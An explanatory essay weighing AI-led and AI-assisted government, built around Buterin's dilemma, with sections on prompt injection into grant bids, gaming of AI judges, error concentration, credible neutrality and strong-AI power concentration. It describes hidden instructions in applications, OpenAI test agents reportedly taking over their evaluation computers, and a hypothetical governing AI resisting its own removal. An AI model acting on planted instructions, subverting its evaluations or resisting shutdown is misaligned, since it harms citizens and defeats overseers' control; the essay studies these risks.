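# Should AI run government? The case that it leads to bad decisions or concentrated power, and the case that it can strengthen decentralised decision-making

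## The question and where the argument comes from

Writers use the phrase "government by artificial intelligence (AI)" for two different arrangements. In AI-led government, an AI system makes decisions that bind a group of people, in place of an elected assembly, an official or the members of an organisation. The group can be a country, a city or an online organisation with a common fund. In AI-assisted government, people make the binding decisions, and AI does supporting work such as summarising documents, drafting text or sorting applications.

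The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. A language model can summarise a budget or compare two bids. An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a series of steps on its own, such as making a payment or casting a vote.

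On 21 February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published a short post on the social network X that has become a reference point for the debate. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single operator can alter it. Buterin argued that an AI that becomes the government makes bad decisions while AI is weak. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him as calling the result "slop", slang for careless machine-made content. Once AI is strong, he argued, the same arrangement is "doom-maximizing", meaning that it invites catastrophe. He also argued that AI used well can give people more power and extend what democratic and decentralised decision-making can do. Decision-making is decentralised when power is spread over many people and no single actor can impose the outcome.

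"Weak" and "strong" need defining before anyone can test this. A weak system is an AI that makes more errors, or is easier for outsiders to manipulate, than the task allows. One mistake in fifty may be tolerable in forwarding letters to the right department but not in deciding who loses a pension. Among forms of manipulation, Buterin worries most about prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into material that an AI reads so that it will follow them. A language model receives its own instructions and that material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a firm could hide a sentence in its bid telling the model to rank that bid highest. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* reported that Buterin had already warned in September 2025 that applicants would do this to any AI that hands out funding.

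A strong system is an AI so capable that people can no longer reliably check, correct or remove it. Its danger depends partly on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend. If a strong system is poorly aligned, nobody can repair the damage. Even a well-aligned system can serve only its owners. Concentration of power means that control over decisions passes to one AI system, or to the few people who control it, and can no longer be effectively challenged. Buterin has since warned about concentration of power in AI companies as well as governments. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported his argument that a closed race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could centralise decisions about the technology. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*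 (2026) reported his view that safety should not depend on one laboratory's decisive lead.

Together, the claims about weak and strong AI form a dilemma, because handing over government early leads to bad decisions and handing it over late means nobody can take it back. The definitions leave a gap between the two, where a system might be reliable enough for its task and still simple enough for officials to check and switch off. Anyone who wants AI to govern has to show that such systems exist and that they stay in the gap as developers improve them. The case for AI government is weaker still if the two conditions overlap, which can happen because a system whose reasoning no official can follow may still act on an instruction hidden in a bid.

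### The shortage of attention

Buterin starts from a difficulty in democracy that is older than AI. A self-governing group faces "many thousands of decisions" across many fields, and most people lack the time or skill to master even one of those fields (quoted in Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). If an organisation put a thousand proposals a year to its members and each took twenty minutes to read, a conscientious member would spend about eight working weeks a year just reading them.

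The organisations he has in mind are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO holds funds on a blockchain and makes decisions by members' votes, usually weighted by tokens, digital units that people can buy and sell. Hopes for such groups were part of the reason for building Ethereum, but Buterin has become one of their sharper critics. In a post that The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reported in January, he described how participation declines: members who must decide something every week vote eagerly for a month, then stop voting or even following the issues. He also described a limit on the security of token voting. Some DAOs vote on facts that other programs rely on, such as a price or the result of an event. An attacker who buys enough tokens can dictate the answer, and the attack can never cost more than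 the market value of all the tokens.

The usual remedy for lack of time is delegation, which means letting someone or something else cast one's vote. Buterin's objection, as Traders Union summarises it, is that supporters have no continuing influence once they have delegated, and that votes become concentrated in a small group of delegates. A member who agrees with a delegate about fees but disagrees about research grants can express that only by withdrawing the vote altogether. Large holders add to the imbalance. Fortune (2026) reported in June that anyone may vote in a DAO but that a few "whales", people with very large holdings, often settle the result. Investors and founders have lost enthusiasm for DAOs. Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, concluded from five years of experiments that governance happened almost anywhere except on the blockchain.

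Buterin's answer is for voters to delegate to software that belongs to them. A personal governance agent is an AI that infers one person's preferences and votes for them, asking them when it is unsure and the matter is important. Proposals to give every citizen a voting bot go back to at least 2018, so the novelty is mostly in the privacy tools and markets that Buterin would build around the agent. In January he said he wanted AI to enhance human intention and judgement, and advised against adopting it at full scale. This fits his earlier views. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), written before the present generation of AI agents existed, argued that some technologies make the world better far more reliably than others, and that people must choose among them deliberately rather than rely on the pursuit of profit.

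Low participation troubles ordinary democracies as well. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce a handbook of 34 chapters by 59 authors. They list low turnout and poor representation among the old problems that AI might ease, and invasion of privacy, bias, manipulation and misinformation among its risks. Because courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems already rely on AI, they consider it too simple to ask whether AI is good or bad for democracy. They ask instead how people should engage with it and on whose terms.

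### A scale of authority

One way to make that question precise is to ask how much an AI system decides. Take a city that wants to replace a bridge and has received eleven bids. It could give an AI system any of five degrees of authority:

1. Summarising. The system condenses each bid to two pages. Officials compare the summaries, consult the originals and choose.
2. Recommending. The system ranks the bids and names a winner, with reasons. An official signs the award or picks another firm.
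3. Deciding unless a person objects. The system announces the winner, and the award takes effect after ten days if no official stops it.
4. Deciding finally. The award binds the city at once, and no official can reverse it.
5. Setting the goals. The system settles how much price should count against durability or local jobs, and whether the city should spend its money on a bridge at all.

Government is AI-assisted when AI summarises or recommends, and AI-led when AI makes final decisions or sets goals. The middle degree could be either, depending on whether officials use their ten days to exercise human oversight, which is a person's duty and power to check an AI's output and overrule it. The system is in effect recommending if officials study each award and stop the bad ones, but it is making the final decisions, after a delay, if nobody reviews them. Recommendations can also become final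 decisions when an official has forty awards to sign in little time. A city can therefore move to AI-led government without changing any rules, so the wording of a law is poor evidence of who decides.

Buterin's warning about weak AI applies most strongly from the middle of the scale upwards. If an AI summary omits the clause that makes a bid worthless, an official who checks the originals can still catch the omission. But once awards take effect by default, a bidder who fools the system has probably won the contract. The warning about strong AI applies mainly to final decisions and goal-setting, where people can no longer reverse the outcome. It can also apply lower on the scale if a system reasons about costs and engineering in ways that no official can follow, because its recommendation is then effectively an order.

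Greater accuracy does not settle which goals a city should pursue. Pournaras and colleagues note that there is no established science for choosing which goal a society should optimise for, and that some researchers doubt whether one should optimise a society at all. AI can still influence this choice. One chapter of their handbook covers AI that helps to design voting rules, which partly determine which preferences prevail.

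The hopeful claim covers summaries and recommendations, and also personal governance agents that vote. The scale measures how much an AI decides, but not how many people hold power. A personal agent votes on routine matters without asking, which puts it near the middle of the scale for its user, but it casts only one vote among many. Power stays as widely spread as before if ten thousand agents each follow a different person. But if they all run on one company's model and share its biases or a hidden instruction, they could let that company decide the result. Buterin's proposal accepts a good deal of automation in order to keep power dispersed.

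### The case for AI in office

Some people see the failings of human government as a reason to give AI authority, arguing that it has no relatives to favour, has no ambitions and doesn't get tired. Albania's government used similar reasoning in September 2025, when it gave an AI system the title of minister and a role in public procurement.

In its strongest form, the argument is that software would be less corruptible and more consistent than officials. An official awarding a bridge contract may have a cousin at one of the firms, a superior who owes a favour, and less patience for the eleventh bid than for the first. The usual safeguard is to appoint more officials to watch, but they may have the same conflicts of interest. Software has no family to enrich or campaign to fund. It can apply the same criteria to every bid, and auditors can run it again with the firms' names swapped to see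 whether the winner changes, which they can't do with an official who remembers the bids. It only has to be better than the office it replaces, which is not hard if that office is corrupt. The argument also requires the software's decision to be final, because firms could bribe any official able to overrule it. People would still control the goals by writing the criteria in public beforehand, and could replace the system if it failed them.

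This is an argument for letting AI make final decisions and against letting it set goals. It works only if the system is capable enough that bidders cannot fool it, but not so powerful that citizens cannot dismiss it. Corruption may also move to the people who buy, configure and update the software, since they do have relatives and ambitions. That risk has little to do with how capable the system is.

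A more sweeping version surfaced on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute among AI companies over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the story, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees of the AI company Anthropic that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed the account. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that he opposed turning over governance to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced his reply at length. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since antiquity. He doubted the promise,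 and held that even if it were true a society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the same argument applied to AI.

Good results would count against Buterin's objection, which predicts bad ones, but they would not answer Amodei's. Amodei also separated government by AI from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, about which his view was mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to keep apart. The blogger Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that they will stay separate. He believes Amodei's denial matches his record, but argues that AI companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and that every alternative he knows of is at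 least as bad, except not building them. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that organisations that give more of themselves over to AI have tended to succeed, so others follow. If that is right, competition may move institutions up the scale whatever their leaders believe.

### What evidence could settle

The claim about weak AI is the easiest to test. Experimenters can give a system cases with known answers and count its errors, plant hidden instructions and measure how often they work, and check whether human reviewers catch the mistakes. The results apply only to the models and tasks tested, and a better model may overturn them within months. Governments that gave decisions to software provide evidence from real cases, including some in which people were harmed. But much of that software was far simpler than a language model, and a scandal does not show how often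 officials working alone would have failed.

We cannot directly test the claim about strong AI against any government's record, because no AI that people are unable to remove has yet governed a country. Theorists can show that power would become concentrated under stated assumptions, such as that rulers make concessions because they need citizens' work and taxes, and critics can then dispute those assumptions. Researchers can also run experiments to look for early signs, such as AI systems that deceive their supervisors or resist correction. Neither theory nor experiment gives a probability of catastrophe that a sceptic would have to accept.

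Experiments useful for testing the claim that AI can strengthen decentralised decision-making compare an AI agent's vote with the vote its user would have cast, or compare groups that deliberate with and without AI. Blockchain organisations are a harder test, with money at stake, votes on a public ledger and participants who try to cheat. But their members are token-holders, not citizens, and a vote weighted by wealth is a poor model of an election. Forecasting contests score people and machines on questions whose answers later become known, so they measure judgement about what will happen, not about what a community should want. Surveys record whether people would accept an AI's authority, and under what conditions. Their results bear directly on Amodei's objection, because AI-led government would need the public's consent to be legitimate, but they are little help in predicting which firm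 the system would choose to build the bridge.

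## Why weak AI systems are expected to govern badly

Weak AI could make fewer mistakes than officials do and still cause more damage, if applicants learn to exploit it or if its mistakes keep harming the same people. Even if it treated everyone fairly, citizens might have no way to tell.

### Instructions planted in applications

Buterin warned about AI that hands out funding in a post of 13 September 2025, reproduced in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025). He expected applicants to insert a jailbreak, text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and the words "gimme all the money" wherever they could. Buterin was replying to Eito Miyamura, head of the company EdisonWatch, who had just shown that a stranger could use a calendar invitation to make ChatGPT leak someone's private emails. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker needed only the victim's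 email address. Attackers would have more to gain from a public fund than from an inbox. Buterin added that putting AI in charge was risky for the usual safety reasons and because, in the near term, it would end in a "big value-destructive splat".

Better training may not remove the weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Engineers learned to stop that attack by making the database treat anything entered in the form as data, but a language model doesn't separate data from instructions. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to limit what a fooled model can do. He cites the rule that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges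 than that person has. A bidder can't award a contract, so under this rule a model reading the bid shouldn't be able to either, though it could still summarise the bid for an official.

Applicants can also deceive or bribe officials, but they cannot practise on them beforehand. If a city uses a model that anyone can rent or download, an attacker can test altered applications on a copy and submit only the one that works. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who makes 5,000 private attempts has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one success, which may then work on the next contract and in every other city that uses the model. By contrast, a firm that has secretly bribed 20 of a city's 100 procurement officials will control a majority only about 5% of the time if the city draws five officials at random for each award, and any official it approaches may report it. Experimenters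 have measured how often planted instructions work, but any success rate above zero is enough for this kind of attack if practice takes little time or money.

A city could copy some of the panel's advantages by hiding which model it uses, limiting attempts or choosing at random among several models. Buterin's alternative, which also relies on variety, is an open market to which developers contribute competing models. Anyone could trigger a spot check, and a human jury aided by language models would judge the models. Variety gives more protection if different models fail in different ways.

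### Writing for the score

An applicant can mislead a model without hiding anything. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies this to AI reviews of scientific papers. If authors revise their papers to suit an AI reviewer, its scores may stop reflecting quality. The study compares AI and human reviews of 984 submissions and simulates authors who keep editing in response to the AI's comments.

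The same thing could happen to a fund that gives grants to small firms and scores applicants partly on their plans to create jobs. In the first year, firms with real plans probably write the most convincing descriptions, so the score predicts job creation reasonably well. By the third year, consultants know which details raise the score and sell that advice to applicants. No applicant has told an outright lie, but the score now mostly measures who hired a consultant.

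Systems can come to exploit an AI judge without anyone intending it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) considers developers who use one language model to judge other systems and keep whatever scores well. It cites an earlier experiment in which the judge's pass rate rose while true accuracy stayed flat. Telling the judge to reason step by step did not help much, and it still passed about 72% of wrong answers. The paper tested a stricter method, in which the judge must commit to its own answer before seeing any others. The competing systems then converged on the judge's answer, and on a task the judge could not solve, results got worse in both runs. This suggests that if a public fund used such a judge, applicants would do best by proposing whatever the model would have proposed itself. That matters little for checking whether someone is old enough for a pension,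 but it is a problem for a research fund, which is supposed to find ideas that its assessors have not had.

Averaging the scores of several evaluators can make gaming less rewarding. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines objections to using one algorithm for every decision in a field. It discusses a model in which gaming raises an applicant's score a lot with one evaluator, while real improvement raises it a little with all of them. Suppose a month of gaming adds ten points with one evaluator and none with the others, while a month of real improvement adds four points with each. If there is only one evaluator, the applicant gains more by gaming. If a city averages five evaluators, gaming adds only two points and improvement still adds four. The paper notes that this would not work if each evaluator gave out its own money, because an applicant could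 game one and apply only there. Averaging also fails if the same trick works on all five.

### Fewer errors in the wrong places

Suppose an office reviews the benefit claims of 10,000 eligible people every three months. Officials wrongly refuse 3%, or 300 people, roughly at random. A model wrongly refuses only 2%, but all 200 of those people belong to a group of 500 who earn irregular pay from several part-time jobs. Its error rate is 40% for that group and zero for everyone else. Officials who get a case wrong may get it right at the next review, but the model will repeat its mistake as long as the claimant's circumstances stay the same.

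| After three reviews | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 900 | 600 |
| People refused at least once | about 873 | 200 |
| People refused all three times | fewer than 1 | 200 |
| Total harm, if it grows with the square of a person's refusals | about 954 | 1,800 |

If every wrong refusal does the same harm, the model is better by a third. But someone who misses one payment may be able to borrow from a relative, while someone who misses three may lose their home. If three missed payments do nine times the harm of one, as assumed in the last row, the model does almost twice as much harm as the officials.

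Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself. They are concerned about one algorithm making the same arbitrary judgement about the same people wherever they apply. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by dividing the number of people whom every decision-maker fails by the number expected from the overall error rate. In the example of the three reviews, independent mistakes at a 2% error rate would leave an average of 0.08 people refused every time, whereas the model leaves 200, or 2,500 times as many.

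The same difference appears on appeal. If another official with the same error rate reviews the officials' 300 wrongful refusals, about nine remain, whereas if the model reviews its own 200, all 200 remain. Sending the model's refusals to an official instead would leave about six, provided that the claimants appeal and the official looks at each case afresh. Past benefit scandals suggest that an office cannot assume this will happen.

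A second AI model would probably be a weaker check than a second official. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options that would mislead people too. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so better models may not solve the problem. In a simulated job market where each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job. Buterin's market of competing models would therefore contain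 less variety than one would expect from the number of developers.

Concentrated errors are also easier to repair. The 200 refusals have one cause, so a single correction fixes them all, and the office can search its records for everyone affected. The officials' 300 mistakes may each have a different cause. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that changing one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining many people, and Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm determines the outcome. But an auditor can still miss the pattern. One who checks 200 of the model's decisions at random will find about four errors, fewer than the six to expect from officials, and may recommend keeping the model. Sorting the sample by type of income would show that four of the ten claimants with irregular pay had received the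 wrong answer.

Officials' errors are probably less scattered than the example assumes. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so people who face one prejudiced manager are likely to face another. They also show that monoculture need not exclude more people overall. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job, whatever method the employers use. The same holds for a grant fund with a fixed number of awards, but not for benefits, where refusing one valid claim does not free a place for anyone else.

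Variation among decision-makers can improve decisions as well as protect people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a group of decision-makers can choose worse overall when all of them adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each one's own method. This is because independent judges have more information between them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one algorithm combining many sources can do better than separate ones, and that the loss is usually modest where decision-makers are free to seek other information. A government office that must use the prescribed system does not have that freedom.

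Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, lists the removal of "noise", or unwanted variation between judgements, as an advantage of algorithms. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated organisations of people who receive algorithmic advice and concluded that removing noise is not always desirable. In the benefits office, noise gives a wrongly refused claimant a better chance next time.

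### Credible neutrality

A benefits office could correct every error it found and still leave claimants suspecting that the system favoured someone. Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality*, set out what a decision procedure needs in order to avoid this. It is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. Each participant must also see that the others can see this, since otherwise they will expect one another to abandon it. Buterin gave four rules:

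1. Do not write specific people or outcomes into the procedure.
2. Publish the rules and let anyone verify that the procedure followed them.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Do not change it too often.

A typical commercial language model would fall short on all four rules. The essay does not discuss such models, but its reasons for the rules show where they fail. Some of these failures are easier to fix than others.

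The first rule would forbid paying Bob for writing good code, even if he deserved it, but would allow a fixed payment to anyone who completes a specified task. Most of the information behind a decision should come from the participants. A language model's decisions also depend heavily on information from its training, and nobody can list the preferences it contains. Audits that swap the names on applications can reveal some of these preferences, but only the biases that somebody thought to look for.

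Openness is more achievable. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. With fixed settings, an outsider can then rerun a decision to confirm it. This proves that the city ran the program it said it ran, but not that the program is fair. Publishing the weights also gives attackers a copy on which to practise manipulating the model. A city that hides its model to prevent this gives up the openness that would let citizens trust it, whereas publishing the rules of an ordinary election does little to help anyone cheat.

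The demand for simplicity is the hardest to meet. Buterin reasoned that someone designing a procedure with fifty interacting settings could probably find a combination that favoured a chosen group, but with only one or two settings would have little room to hide such favouritism. Language models have billions of settings, and developers have usually made them more capable partly by adding more. An official's brain is no simpler, and Buterin also treats a committee that hands out a billion dollars for cancer research as less neutral than a patent open to any inventor. Replacing such a committee with a model may therefore reduce neutrality only a little, whereas replacing a vote or an auction would reduce it a lot.

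A city could satisfy the fourth rule by downloading a model and keeping it unchanged for years. Buterin's reason for the rule is that each revision gives insiders, who now know who stands to gain, a new opportunity to favour their friends. But an unchanged model keeps its known faults and gives attackers a fixed target, and updating it often enough to solve that problem would break the rule. This weakens the argument that AI government is defensible because models will soon be better, since citizens can get the better models only through updates they must take on trust.

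A city that used a frozen, published model might satisfy two of the four rules, though its system would be somewhat less secure. According to the essay, no procedure is completely neutral, and a procedure must also solve the problem it exists for, so breaking a rule does not automatically disqualify it. The essay says an imperfect procedure may be acceptable if it has a time limit or people can easily leave it. Members of an online organisation can often leave, but a benefit claimant usually has nowhere else to apply.

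### The comparison with officials

One reply to all these objections is that human government is not very good either. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that the choice is between digital algorithms and the flawed human ones already in use, meaning people's mental habits and the procedures of their institutions. Officials get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they believe, and groups of them suppress dissent. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai note that decisions on disability benefits in the United States differ markedly from one official to another. They cite estimates that algorithms could cut the jailing of people awaiting trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, or help inspectors find up to 600% more violations of water-pollution rules. Like the advocates of AI in office, they ask only that a system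 do better than what it replaces.

This is a strong argument against rejecting AI on the grounds that it makes mistakes. But the estimates cover only narrow predictions with a measurable outcome, such as whether a factory is breaking the rules, and they are projections of what would happen if agencies adopted the tools. Coglianese and Lai also set conditions that exclude much of what governments do. An agency needs enough money and expertise, and plenty of relevant data that still match the people it serves. It must also state its goal with mathematical precision, including how much accuracy it would give up for a fairer distribution. A benefits office can perhaps do that, but when a city chooses between a bridge and a hospital, the goal itself is not yet agreed, and it is the council's job to settle it.

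The comparison also tends to assume that applicants' behaviour won't change. In a trial on old claims, a model might make errors in 2% of cases, compared with 3% for officials, but none of those claimants was trying to fool the model. Once it takes over, 200 in every 10,000 applicants might learn a trick that always works, which would roughly double its error rate to 4%. Officials face fraud too, so a fair trial would let people adapt to both the model and the officials.

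Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the "Awful Human Argument", their name for the claim that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They think this claim, like the hope that people and machines will decide better together, is far too optimistic when the decisions are about human beings. Their scepticism therefore extends to AI-assisted government. Neither side can show in general whether AI or officials decide better, because that depends on which officials, which system and which decision one compares.

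### What better models would fix

Much of this weakness is temporary, because better models misread fewer documents, miss fewer clauses and cope better with unusual cases such as irregular pay. If the benefit model's error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, it would still wrongly refuse the same ten people every time, but officials would have time to examine ten appeals carefully.

Better models also make manipulation more expensive, but how much this helps depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose each private attempt costs an attacker one cent. If one attempt in a thousand works, the 5,000 attempts that almost guarantee success cost $50. If one in a million works, the same near-certainty costs about $50,000. Nobody would spend that to obtain a single benefit payment, but a construction firm might spend it to win a bridge contract. Better models could therefore become safe for small,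 routine decisions long before they are safe for large contracts. Gaming persists because applicants can also use better models to write whatever the city's model scores highly. Improvement does not reduce the problem of simplicity, since greater accuracy does not make a system's reasoning easier for citizens to inspect.

Governments may also give AI authority based more on what people believe it can do than on what it can do. In the "Slopworld" scenario, a piece of fiction with a commentary, mediocre AI ruins society in this way. A company dismisses 99% of its architects and sells buildings designed through a chatbot. The buildings are unpleasant to live in, but they are cheap and customers cannot judge the designs. Other industries follow. Experts who object seem to be protecting their jobs, and fewer and fewer experts remain to correct the systems' mistakes or produce good work for new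 models to learn from. Eventually an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

The story's author considers this outcome very unlikely and expects that public hostility to AI would bring regulation first. Models have also advanced far beyond the point where they stall in the story. But the mechanism it describes requires only that confidence in AI grow faster than ability. It works even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because a well-meaning system can still do a job badly. In government, the customer who cannot judge the design would be a minister, and the tenants would be citizens with no other state to move to. A government therefore has reason to keep experts on its staff even after an AI system outperforms them in trials, because without them nobody could tell when the system's work began to get worse.

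## Why strong AI systems are expected to concentrate power

Expert staff protect a government only while they can understand what its AI is doing. If they can't, citizens could lose control of the government even if it makes very few mistakes. Writers on the subject describe three ways this might happen. An AI might gain power that nobody could take back. The people who control an AI might use it to rule everyone else. Or citizens might lose their influence gradually, without anyone seizing power, because the state no longer needs them.

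### An AI that nobody can remove

Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of its health service. Developers cannot write down everything patients care about, so they train the system on results they can measure, such as deaths and waiting times. It ends up giving too little weight to pain, which the statistics barely record. A minister who made the same mistake would probably lose office in time. But a system that plans ahead may treat its own removal as an obstacle, because it cannot reduce deaths once someone has switched it off or changed its instructions. Staying in charge is useful for almost any goal, so the system could resist removal without hating people or valuing power for its own sake. If it also runs the payroll, the medical records and the hospitals' computers, it may be able to make removal too disruptive to attempt.

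Even slightly wrong goals could do serious harm, because much of the harm comes from being unable to replace the system. A governing system might have a 2% chance each year of its goals going wrong, perhaps through a faulty update. If officials can replace it within the year, they should expect one bad year in fifty. If nobody can, every year after the failure is also bad, and the expected number over the same fifty years rises to about 19.

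Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that people could not keep control of superintelligence. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, defines meaningful human control by five properties:

- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing.
- Goal modification: they can change what it pursues.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits on what it does.
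- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: they can stop it altogether.

Democracies require much the same of their governments, which must give reasons, carry out new laws, respect constitutional limits, obey the courts and leave office when they lose elections.

Aguirre expects all five to fail. If the system's goals differ from ours, controlling it becomes a contest with a faster and more capable opponent. Even if its goals are perfect, it thinks too fast and in too much depth for anyone to direct it. He compares this to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. When the executive takes half a working day to answer a question, the manager who asked it waits five weeks. The staff soon learn to decide things for themselves, and the executive stops running the company without anyone having rebelled. Competition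 also pushes companies and countries to delegate more to AI and check it less.

The analogy shows convincingly that a slow supervisor cannot review individual decisions. It is weaker evidence that supervision must fail altogether. Shareholders cannot review a company's decisions either, but they keep some control by hiring auditors and dismissing managers. Controlling an AI system this way would require auditors who are fast enough and whom the system cannot fool. Aguirre accepts that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers built it from formally verified systems (programs with mathematical proofs of how they behave) and extended its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require reversing almost everything about current practice.

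Paul Christiano has given a more urgent version of the warning. He helped invent the main method of training chatbots from human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In lectures he gave in Toronto in November, reproduced in Rob Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and determine what happens on Earth, and that even the US president is as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military.

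Christiano's explanation starts with training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to pursue them, including by cheating. Penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. In a recent incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano argues that this followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He fears that with a much more capable system, such an incident could grow until it became irreversible. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) suggests that many people doubt this last step. Zvi accepts it but lists several reasons it might not happen. The system might stop once it had its reward, or hold back because of the risks, or people might notice while they could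 still act.

Christiano's estimates have changed quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the November podcast he described the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than to 1%. In the lectures he compared the chance of takeover to a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest path, which he does not expect. He stressed that he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion. The estimates show how alarmed a well-informed specialist has become, but they can't be checked against past cases.

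Aguirre and Christiano both fear that AI could take power without a government appointing it to office. If they are right, keeping AI out of government would not make anyone safe, though appointing it would give it access to public money, records and armed forces that it would otherwise have to gain itself.

### Power for whoever controls the AI

An AI that reliably obeys its owners would remove that danger but create another, because, as Buterin has pointed out, putting an AI in charge may in practice give power to whoever can upgrade it. If a parliament let an AI set the national budget, and a dozen engineers at the supplier could change the model, voters would struggle to distinguish a routine repair from a change that sends more money to districts the governing party needs to win. The engineers would have more say over the budget than parliament, and so would anyone able to threaten or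 dismiss them.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Such a group has always needed helpers who could refuse, but advanced AI could replace them in three ways. A head of state could automate the army and the civil service with systems loyal to one person. A developer could build secret loyalties into models that the state later installs, and those models might pass the loyalties on when they help build their successors. Finally, a few people in a company or government could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion.

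Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, makes the same point about ordinary institutions. Employees sometimes refuse unethical work or report it to the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians. He calls these restraints implicit guardrails, because they protect people even though no law created them. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 200 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing or talking to a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply in silence is about one in 28,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 60%. The calculation exaggerates how safe we are now, because real people influence one another, and fear or loyalty can keep thousands in line, as many atrocities show. Even so, when an order needs fewer people, fewer have the opportunity to refuse.

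This danger is somewhat less likely if AI takes power for itself, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that follows orders, whereas Aguirre expects that whoever first builds superintelligence will soon lose control of it. Better alignment would make AI less likely to take power but more useful to a person who wants to. One kind of takeover could also lead to the other. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to check it, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power for itself.

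### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI did as it was told and nobody planned to take over. According to the paper, states serve their citizens partly because of explicit mechanisms such as elections, and partly because they depend on citizens' work and cooperation. It argues that this dependence may matter more, and that we underestimate it because we have never seen a state without it.

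They examine three forms of it:

- Taxes. Most governments live on what their citizens produce, so they have reason to keep them educated and productive. For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, revenue would come from AI profits, and neglecting the schools would cost the treasury little.
- Force. A government can't mistreat too badly the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police. Automated forces have no families in the crowd, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew.
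- Law. People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion at each stage. If AI did this work, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI of their own.

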